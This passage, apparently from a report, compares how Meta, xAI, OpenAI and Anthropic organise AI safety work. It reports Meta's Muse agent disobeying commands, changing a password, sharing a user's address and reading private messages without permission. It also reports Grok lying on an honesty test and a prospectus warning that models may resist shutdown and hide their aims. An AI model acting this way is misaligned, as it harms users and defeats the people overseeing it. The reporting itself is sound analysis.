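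The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* gives a less flattering account of how the delay ended. By April Meta had a version it could have released, but in tests with employees the agent sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. The company spent months on fixes. In August an agent from Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, became popular. Zuckerberg met Wang and Nat Friedman, the head of AI products, and told them Muse was ready despite the risks, according to three unnamed people who knew about the meeting. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew about recent tests, including one in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission.

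Meta disputes that Instinct was the reason. Both accounts could be largely true, since a company can delay a product for months over safety and then rush to release it when a rival appears. The dates fit the theory that a large company with a business to defend will hurry when it faces a new competitor. But Instinct was a very small company, and it must have felt pressure to launch as well.

Safety staff could not have used Meta's framework to stop this release, because an agent that changes a password or buys from a fake shop doesn't meet the framework's definition of a catastrophe. Meta also requires an ordinary risk review before each launch, but according to the sources, Zuckerberg made the decision. After the release, Muse gave a user's address to a seller without permission and read another user's private messages. The Indian Express calls such cases "hiccups". About 1.8 million people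 were using the agent every day.

Meta had hired specialists for this kind of problem in June. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reported that three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests and protects AI systems, were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs with members of their team. Bo Li and Dawn Song would report to Friedman, and Sanmi Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's fundamental research lab. None would report to the Director of Alignment and Risk. Under Friedman, Li and Song would have worked close to the agent's builders, but he was also responsible for shipping it.

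Meta hired an entire safety team from Virtue AI in June and let it go about four months later, in October. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," a spokesperson told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. Asianet Newsable's *META Parts Ways With Virtue AI Hires* adds that the spokesperson blamed "clashing work styles" and said the labs were still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. The news came 24 days after Muse's launch, but no public evidence connects the two. The episode suggests that a rich company can hire safety staff more easily than it can give them a lasting place.

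### xAI before the sale

xAI had far fewer safety staff than Meta or Google. *The Washington Post* reported, from unnamed sources, that its safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. In January 2026 CNN reported that three people who worked on safety had announced their departures. One was Norman Mu, who had led the team while it produced xAI's first risk framework and first model cards. Another was Vincent Stark, the head of product safety. They left before Musk announced the sale to SpaceX, so the sale can't be the whole reason for the team's decline.

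xAI was also slow to publish its rules. A draft framework from February 2025 applied only to future models that xAI wasn't yet developing. xAI promised a revised version within three months and missed the deadline. It published the final version, the Risk Management Framework, in August 2025, covering malicious use and loss of control. xAI promised that its models would answer no more than one in twenty restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons. It also promised to release only models that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to be dishonest.

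xAI's limit on lying was very loose. Grok 4, released in July 2025, lied 43% of the time by xAI's own measurement and still passed. Meta reported that Muse Spark lied about 11% of the time on the same test in April 2026. In Meta's tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave honest answers only 44.1% of the time. If the two companies score the test in the same way, Gemini would have exceeded xAI's limit, even though Google has much larger safety teams.

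xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 without a system card, and later did the same with Grok 4. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 with no account of its safety tests. xAI published a card for Grok 4 about six weeks after its release, on the same day as the final framework, and issued cards for several later models in 2025, including Grok 4.1. Its record was improving before it became part of SpaceX, but the improvement depended on very few people.

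Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, saying xAI had punished him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) gives details of the complaint as TechCrunch reported it. Kim says he repeatedly objected that xAI wasn't making safety a priority. He worried that Grok could encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. After Grok compared itself to Hitler in July 2025, he worked on reassessing its political bias. These are Kim's claims, and no court has tested them.

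### xAI inside SpaceX

According to Nolan, Jimmy Ba left xAI soon after Musk announced the sale, leaving six of the company's twelve founders, including Musk. The Slop's *All xAI cofounders have left Elon Musk's AI company* later reported that all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left, eight of them since January. Tokenfeed's *SpaceXAI is bleeding talent as fast as it merges companies* reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left since February. Both outlets are news aggregators, and neither is a strong source for exact numbers.

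Former employees told The Verge that safety work had collapsed. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," one said in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeats a claim from the same reporting that Musk pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship. These accounts come from a handful of unnamed former employees, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations, but they fit with other evidence, such as the departures in January.

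Musk described the exits as part of a restructuring to make the company faster. In a recorded staff meeting, he named four product areas, which Particle.news' *xAI Founder Exodus Deepens After SpaceX Merger and Musk’s Reorg* lists as the main Grok model and voice, coding, image generation, and an automation project called Macrohard. Safety isn't one of the four, though safety staff could in principle work inside each area. Musk said on X that safety was everyone's job, and he dismissed separate safety departments as a way to reassure outsiders.

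His answer has some merit, because engineers do have to take responsibility for the risks they create. But in the three-lines model that Schuett described, other people also check their work. By late 2026, no one appeared to have publicly taken over Ba's responsibility for safety.

In June, Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink satellite business, took over the team of several hundred experts who train Grok, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported. The team's work affects how Grok behaves, so it has some bearing on safety. Daily Tribune's *xAI shakes up Grok leadership* (2026) linked the appointment to Musk's growing reliance on SpaceX executives he trusts. The appointment ties xAI more closely to its parent, SpaceX, but does not provide an independent check on xAI's models.

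### What joining a conglomerate brought

In theory, joining a conglomerate should give an AI developer more assets at risk, more lawyers and auditors, and steadier funding. SpaceX clearly brought more assets. The deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so the assets available to pay for a Grok accident rose about fivefold, if courts can reach the parent's assets. Kim has already named SpaceX as a defendant over events that took place months before it owned xAI.

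The extra assets may not change much. In the earlier example, a precaution was worth buying only for a company with more than $200 billion at stake. If courts could collect xAI's full market value, it would have bought the precaution even as a stand-alone company. If they could collect only a tenth, xAI would have had $25 billion at stake before the sale and $125 billion after it, both too little to justify the precaution.

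xAI's general counsel and chief financial officer both left in the year before its sale to SpaceX. As a listed company, SpaceX must now tell investors about serious risks, but no public document shows its lawyers or auditors reviewing a Grok release. Its reviewers know about launch failures, not chatbots, so any useful layer of review for Grok would have to be new. Meta built its layers of review over many years, partly because a regulator forced it to.

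SpaceX's share sale gave xAI access to far more capital for chips and electricity, but the shares xAI's employees received helped some of them leave and start their own companies. Selling xAI to a bank or another investor would presumably have had the same effect, so the departures after February are poor evidence that conglomerates drive away safety staff.

### The owner or the company

Musk owned and ran xAI before and after the sale, and most of the worst evidence comes from before it: the tiny safety team, the missing system cards, Kim's dismissal and the sexualised images that Grok made of real people in late 2025. What followed looks like a continuation, so the sale probably explains little. It probably also explains little about the loss of Ba, who might have stayed without the sale but would still have worked for Musk.

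Meta's history also suggests that factors other than ownership affect safety work. Its corporate form and controlling shareholder stayed the same from 2023 to 2026, yet it broke up one safety team, wrote two frameworks, built a new alignment group and began to publish long reports with unflattering results. Several other changes could explain the improvement. Meta's models became more dangerous, Wang brought in people from Scale AI, and in 2026 a California law that also applies to xAI began to require published frameworks and whistleblower protection.

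By the end of 2026 both labs belonged to listed conglomerates under a dominant owner, but they handled safety very differently. Meta names the job titles of the people who approve a model, while xAI doesn't appear to name anyone. Meta's age and long experience with regulators probably explain much of the gap, and Zuckerberg's and Musk's opinions probably explain some of the rest. Zuckerberg has argued in public that alignment is a selling point and that a company that neglects it will fall behind. Musk's former employees say he treats many safeguards as censorship. Either man could change his mind and his company's policy within days. A safety researcher at Meta works under better rules than one at xAI, but the Muse launch suggests that Zuckerberg, too, can decide safety matters himself when a rival gets ahead.

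## Case histories: OpenAI and Anthropic without a parent company

Safety staff at Meta and xAI work for owners who also want AI features for a social network. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company that needs new models for a search engine or messaging app, and this could protect their safety staff. But investors, paying customers, rivals and governments have each put pressure on at least one of the two companies since 2023.

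### OpenAI's staff and investors in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later said that he had misled the board "on multiple occasions" about the company's safety processes, according to Fortune (2024), and that he hadn't told it about the launch of ChatGPT.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a mass departure would probably have ended the deal. Altman returned, and Toner lost her board seat.

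The board never claimed that Altman had released a dangerous model, so investors weren't overruling a safety decision when they pushed for his return. But OpenAI's directors have known since then that staff and investors can undo a decision that threatens the value of their shares. This pressure would have been weaker at a lab owned by a conglomerate. DeepMind's staff would have had less reason to revolt, because they own shares in Alphabet, which they can sell on any trading day and whose price depends much less on who runs the lab.

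### A fifth of the compute

Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the four years. A separate group, Safety Systems, dealt with the misuse of OpenAI's existing models, as Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* explains.

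The promise could mean a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 compute in each of the four years, or a fifth spread over all four, which is 5% a year. Even the larger amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year, about 2% after two and under 1% after three.

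Superalignment apparently never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and its compute budget had never come close to the promised 20%. The sources were unnamed and some may have had grievances, but Leike said publicly at about the same time that his team had struggled for compute.

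Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Within days, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups. Leike wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic two weeks later.

OpenAI had launched its model GPT-4o the same week, one day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Washington Post* later reported that evaluators had only about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

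A conglomerate's lab would have faced both pressures. Google's researchers also compete with paying customers for chips, and Google rushed Gemini out in response to OpenAI. Google could more easily have paid for extra compute, but money probably wasn't the main obstacle at OpenAI. OpenAI knew how many machines it had when it made the promise and could have reserved a fifth of them before sharing out the rest, but nobody outside the company could force it to.

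### Six changes in three years

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff often enough that a list is the easiest way to follow it.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Created Superalignment under Sutskever and Leike |
| May 2024 | Dissolved Superalignment after both leaders resigned |
| October 2024 | Closed AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, as its leader Miles Brundage left |
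| February 2026 | Closed the small Mission Alignment team and made its head, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist |
| July 2026 | Put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of research and safety |
| End of July 2026 | Divided Preparedness work by subject among existing teams, though it denies disbanding the team |

According to Stan, the July 2026 merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, left at the time of the merger. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, among the year's departures.

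Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the merger to staff in a memo. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, by aidatumpoint, quotes him as writing that "we are training models at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had become much shorter, and that the demands on safety kept increasing. His solution was to put the people who test models closer to the people who train them, which gives the testers better access but less independence.

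Saachi Jain, whom OpenAI first named interim head of Safety Systems, now runs safety under Glaese, who reports to Chen. This puts two research executives between the company's head of safety and Altman. In the article that OpenAI disputes, Constantin argued that splitting the Preparedness work adds to the problem because no single team now sees all the catastrophic risks together. A model that is moderately good at both hacking and improving itself might worry one team assessing both abilities more than two teams assessing one each.

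David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned later in 2026. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had also dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation.

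Chen's memo suggests that the speed of the race drove the July merger. DeepMind faces the same race, but Google responded a few weeks later by moving its responsibility team out of the lab, so the same pressure can lead to opposite structures. A lab inside a listed conglomerate wouldn't face the pressure of a planned share sale, as OpenAI does, though there is little evidence that this affected the reorganisation.

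### Who can hold back an OpenAI model

Jain's teams test the models, but Altman or someone he designates decides on releases, and the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. The committee could delay releases even before OpenAI's agreement with California, as OpenAI (2025) stated ahead of an AI summit in Paris.

The committee seems to have used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had delayed releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). That campaign opposed OpenAI's restructuring and has little reason to flatter the company, but it calls the evidence limited. No similar testimony exists for DeepMind's safety councils or Meta's director of alignment and risk. This counts in OpenAI's favour, but the committee gets its authority from the company's nonprofit origins and its agreement with California. A parent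 company could set up a similar committee for its own lab.

OpenAI may also adjust its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, The Decoder reported when the current Preparedness Framework came out in April 2025. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions would make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its requirements quietly, but the clause still lets the least careful developer influence how careful OpenAI has to be. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the clause may change.

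In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Altman had promised them the same access as employees, but the pilot falls well short of that. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' copy of an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The assessors check the company's safety claims, but its leaders still decide whether to release a model.

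### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, which makes the company a harder test than OpenAI for the view that commercial pressure always wins. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level matched a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. If its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, Anthropic would stop training more powerful ones, or delay releasing them, until the safeguards caught up.

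The levels had some practical effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third-level safeguards, including better protection against theft and filters for questions about biological weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. But the safeguards were ready in time, so the company didn't have to choose between delaying the model and breaking its promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. It separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do alone. The company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of its goals and Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and can go to outside reviewers. An appendix covers its commitments in relation to competitors. Anthropic would delay development if it thought it was leading the race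 and the risk of catastrophe was significant. *Semafor* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had become hard to interpret, because a model could do well enough to cause concern without anyone being able to show that it was dangerous. Governments hadn't introduced the rules the company had hoped its example would encourage. One company might be unable to achieve some of the highest-level safeguards, such as stopping a hostile state from stealing a model. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind only Anthropic while competitors raced ahead, and he denied that the company was giving in to the market.

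These reasons rest on an argument about what a pause by one company would achieve. If the most careful developer stops, the others continue, and the least careful of them set the pace. The careful developer also loses influence over new laws and access to the most advanced models, which its safety researchers need to study. The argument assumes that rivals are unlikely to slow down in response, and that Anthropic's own presence in the race does not make them go faster. Anthropic's quick growth in 2026 gives some reason to doubt the second assumption, since it gave OpenAI a strong new competitor for business customers.

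Critics thought Anthropic had kept its promise only while doing so required little sacrifice. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the pause was the only part of the policy that bound the company, and that Anthropic will now grade itself on its own goals. It notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

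The critics' strongest point is that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are ahead, and Anthropic now makes no such promise for that situation. But the old promise was already weaker than it looked, because the October 2024 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 turned that exception into the general rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has the appendix on competitors.

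The pressure came from rivals, and a lab inside a conglomerate would have faced it too. Google's Frontier Safety Framework also makes adopting some safeguards depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. A rich parent company would have made a pause easier to survive, but Google hasn't promised to pause alone either.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

On the day version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and told him to remove the company's limits on military use of Claude by the end of the week. A person familiar with the matter told CNN that the two events were unrelated, though some commentators connected them. Anthropic is unlikely to have rewritten its whole policy in a day, and its refusal of Hegseth's demand doesn't fit the theory that it changed the policy to please him.

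Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military was soon using Claude in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

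The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of people in the United States. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. He also said that AI could combine scattered but legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law didn't yet prevent this. The Pentagon held that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that a supplier's objections could interfere with an operation.

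On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Seventeen former national security officials later told a court that this order of events suggested he had decided first and found reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

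### Two courts, two answers

The government used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won in California in August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation under the first law was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation of the company as a supply chain risk. The decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), depended largely on the definition of that term. A 2018 law defines it as the risk that someone may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the law required malice. The majority disagreed and considered it enough that Anthropic trained restrictions into Claude, that Claude had refused some tasks for government users, and that the two sides had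 recently argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. The judges also rejected the free-speech claim, because in their view the Pentagon had acted over a contract term and not over Anthropic's support for regulation.

Some of the evidence was weaker than the majority's conclusion suggests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the problems with refused tasks. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

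Under the ruling, a safety measure can count as evidence against the company that built it. This could worry a conglomerate as much as a stand-alone developer. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the decision creates uncertainty for contractors in general.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, before the court had decided, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s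 Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until Anthropic wins, defence contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

### What refusing cost, and why Google signed

The lost $200 million contract itself cost Anthropic little, because the sum is slightly more than one day's sales at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It would have mattered more in 2025, when $200 million was about 4% of the year's revenue.

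The indirect cost is larger but harder to measure. Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has made that finding. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection. But its sales grew several times over in the months after the designation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept selling Claude to customers outside defence. The refusal also brought the company favourable publicity, and Claude's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. Customers who care about safety may have replaced some of those who were frightened off.

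OpenAI announced a classified agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Altman said it covered the same two concerns, and OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later after heavy criticism. Google's April agreement also has limits, but Turner regards them as non-binding. Anthropic wanted limits it could enforce, both in the contract and in the model itself. That was the main difference between the agreements, since none of the three companies said it wanted to build autonomous weapons or spy on Americans.

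The same government customer pressed Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a lab inside a conglomerate faces this pressure too, and probably more of it, because Google has many other government contracts to lose. Having no parent company made it easier for Anthropic to refuse, but OpenAI, which also had none, signed.

The Pentagon hasn't softened its position since. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, went on CNBC the day after Anthropic's listing and called the company "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. Either the terms are broader than Anthropic has said publicly, or Michael was exaggerating.

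### The prospectus and the vow

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Nearly a third of its 335 pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down. It also wrote that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and build safeguards.

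Other passages concern the safety work itself. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Models have also become better at hiding their aims, and the company said that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident. That warning describes the same problem Shavell did, and Anthropic's lack of a rich parent makes the problem slightly worse.

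Amodei took quite a different tone on the day of the listing, writing, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to the Hindustan Times. He promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, taking as long as needed to be confident they were safe and would stay under human control.

The two can be reconciled only if his promise means less than it seems to. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A company can honestly say that it takes "as long as is necessary" if it alone judges how long that is. The message includes no test, deadline or outside judge. Unlike the Responsible Scaling Policy, it also makes no exception for a rival that is ahead.

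The prospectus deserves more weight than a celebratory message because misleading investors carries legal risk. But lawyers write risk factors to protect the company and list almost anything that could go wrong, so a long list doesn't prove that executives expect any of it.

Anthropic's record supports half of Amodei's vow. It refused political pressure when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude, although refusing did the company some harm. But it seems to have yielded to business pressure when it gave up its promise to pause because competitors weren't making one. *The State of AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation in September started a public argument about safety, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

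The listing has added a new pressure. Shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and were trading at about $87.63 before the market opened the next morning, which cut the paper value of each founder's holding by about $2.3 billion. Outside shareholders still can't force a release, but the founders and thousands of employees now see every day what investors think a delay would cost them. Staff at DeepMind and Meta have faced this pressure for years, though a late model affects Alphabet's share price much less.

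## Laws, regulators' orders and internal review

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it took on legal duties that Alphabet and Meta have had for years. Alphabet and Meta also have other duties, many left over from privacy cases unrelated to AI. The staff who carry out these duties form a large company's compliance layer. Meta's compliance layer is the easiest to study because lawsuits and a Senate inquiry have made public many of the company's internal messages and some of its researchers' testimony.

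### What Meta's privacy order requires

In 2012 Facebook (now Meta) accepted a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC later accused the company of breaking the order, including by misleading users about how much control they had over their data. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms, which appear in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020).

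Before Meta releases any new or modified product, it has to review the risks to users' personal data and record whether it approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it. A product that poses a material risk, such as one directed at minors, needs a longer report that lists the safeguards Meta knew about but didn't adopt, with the reason for each. Every quarter a compliance officer sends the reports to Mark Zuckerberg and to an outside assessor, who examines the whole privacy programme every two years until 2040.

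Meta chooses the assessor, but an FTC official has to approve the choice. Meta can't dismiss the assessor or the chief privacy officer for products without a majority vote of a committee of independent directors. The committee meets the assessor every quarter without managers in the room. According to an FTC fact sheet, Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance, at the risk of civil and criminal penalties. Meta's AI safety staff don't seem to have protection like the privacy officer's, since the Director of Alignment and Risk works for Alexandr Wang.

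The order does little for AI safety directly because it covers personal data. A review under it should catch an agent that gives a user's address to a seller, but Muse still did this after its launch. The order doesn't require Meta to assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the assessor can't block a product. The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* of 2023 would have barred Meta from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps, but Meta challenged the proposal in court.

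Other conglomerates also entered AI with legal obligations from older products. Google has been under an FTC order since 2011 because of Buzz, a failed social network. Twitter accepted a stricter order in 2022, before it became X and merged with xAI. Grok's owner therefore probably inherited a privacy programme that xAI would not have had to build on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such obligations from older products, although OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general imposes similar ones for safety.

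### Software instead of reviewers

Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's risk reviews. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of them. TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments*, which relays the NPR report, adds that the plan also covered AI safety and risks to young people. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the conditions to meet before launch.

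Meta said that people would still handle complex cases and software would decide only low-risk ones, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. Products in the EU would keep a separate review. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025) quotes a former executive who thought automating the assessments would make harm more likely.

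Meta's figures are plausible, because most changes to an app are small. But the product team describes its own risks, so the software will probably miss dangers that the team overlooked or played down. If Meta reviewed 20,000 changes a year (an invented number) and software decided 18,000 of them, wrongly clearing one in 200 would let 90 risky changes reach users without human review. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and they may do better on the hard cases if software takes the easy ones. Meta hasn't published an error rate for the software or for its human reviewers.

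The FTC order didn't prevent automated review, because it requires a review and a written record but doesn't require a person to do the review. Meta cut jobs in its risk-review department in October 2025, five months after the NPR report.

### Lawyers and child-safety research

Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that company lawyers had restricted their work. Both had studied harm to users of Meta's virtual reality headsets. Their testimony appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026). They traced the restrictions to 2021, when Frances Haugen, another former employee, gave Congress internal research about Instagram's effects on teenagers.

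Sattizahn said that lawyers limited a study's topics and questions before it began. He said they made researchers hire outside contractors to collect the data so that Meta could have anything too sensitive erased, and that they changed the findings in finished reports or told researchers to remove them. In one interview in Germany, a boy said that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was about eight or nine, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said that Meta then told the team to delete its notes and recordings. He also said that lawyers had told him dozens of times that such data was dangerous to hold because an outside audit would show that Meta had known about the harm.

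Savage had proposed a study of the actual ages of the headsets' users. By her account, Meta's chief technology officer approved it with more than $1 million of funding, and the company then cancelled it without explanation. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13. Savage thought a better method of identifying children would have forced Meta to close a great many accounts.

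Meta disputes the claims. Sattizahn told the senators that a Meta spokesman had cited more than 180 studies on subjects including harm to young people, and objected that the number means little if lawyers prune the studies. After a later court ruling about similar advice, the company said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Sattizahn lost his job at Meta in 2024 and may have a grievance, but both witnesses testified under oath and there is other evidence.

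Washington, D.C., is suing Meta over teenagers' mental health. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, Judge Yvonne Williams examined four documents from late 2022 and 2023. In two of them, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove findings that Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health.

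Conversations between lawyers and clients are normally confidential, but not if they help the client commit a crime or fraud. Williams found probable cause to apply that exception and ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She did not decide whether Meta had acted on the advice. Meta hadn't disputed the messages' accuracy, so they are good evidence of what the lawyers recommended.

Other judges have seen such advice differently. A federal judge in California refused in January 2026 to apply the crime-fraud exception to certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). A magistrate judge in the same litigation protected lawyers' messages urging changes to a slide deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). The D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's order stand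 in July, but only because she had made no "clear and indisputable error". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that she had endangered routine advice about limiting litigation risk. Lawyers everywhere give such advice, but when safety researchers follow it, it can prevent anyone from finding out how common a harm is.

Two more researchers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, went public with their claims in July 2026. Their lawyers allege that Meta dismissed both for helping the Senate, according to a letter to the company from the committee's chairman, Grassley (2026). The lawyers say Meta's human resources staff deleted a post in which DeFriez had shared press coverage of the claims, and later told him that a reorganisation had eliminated his role. No court has tested this account.

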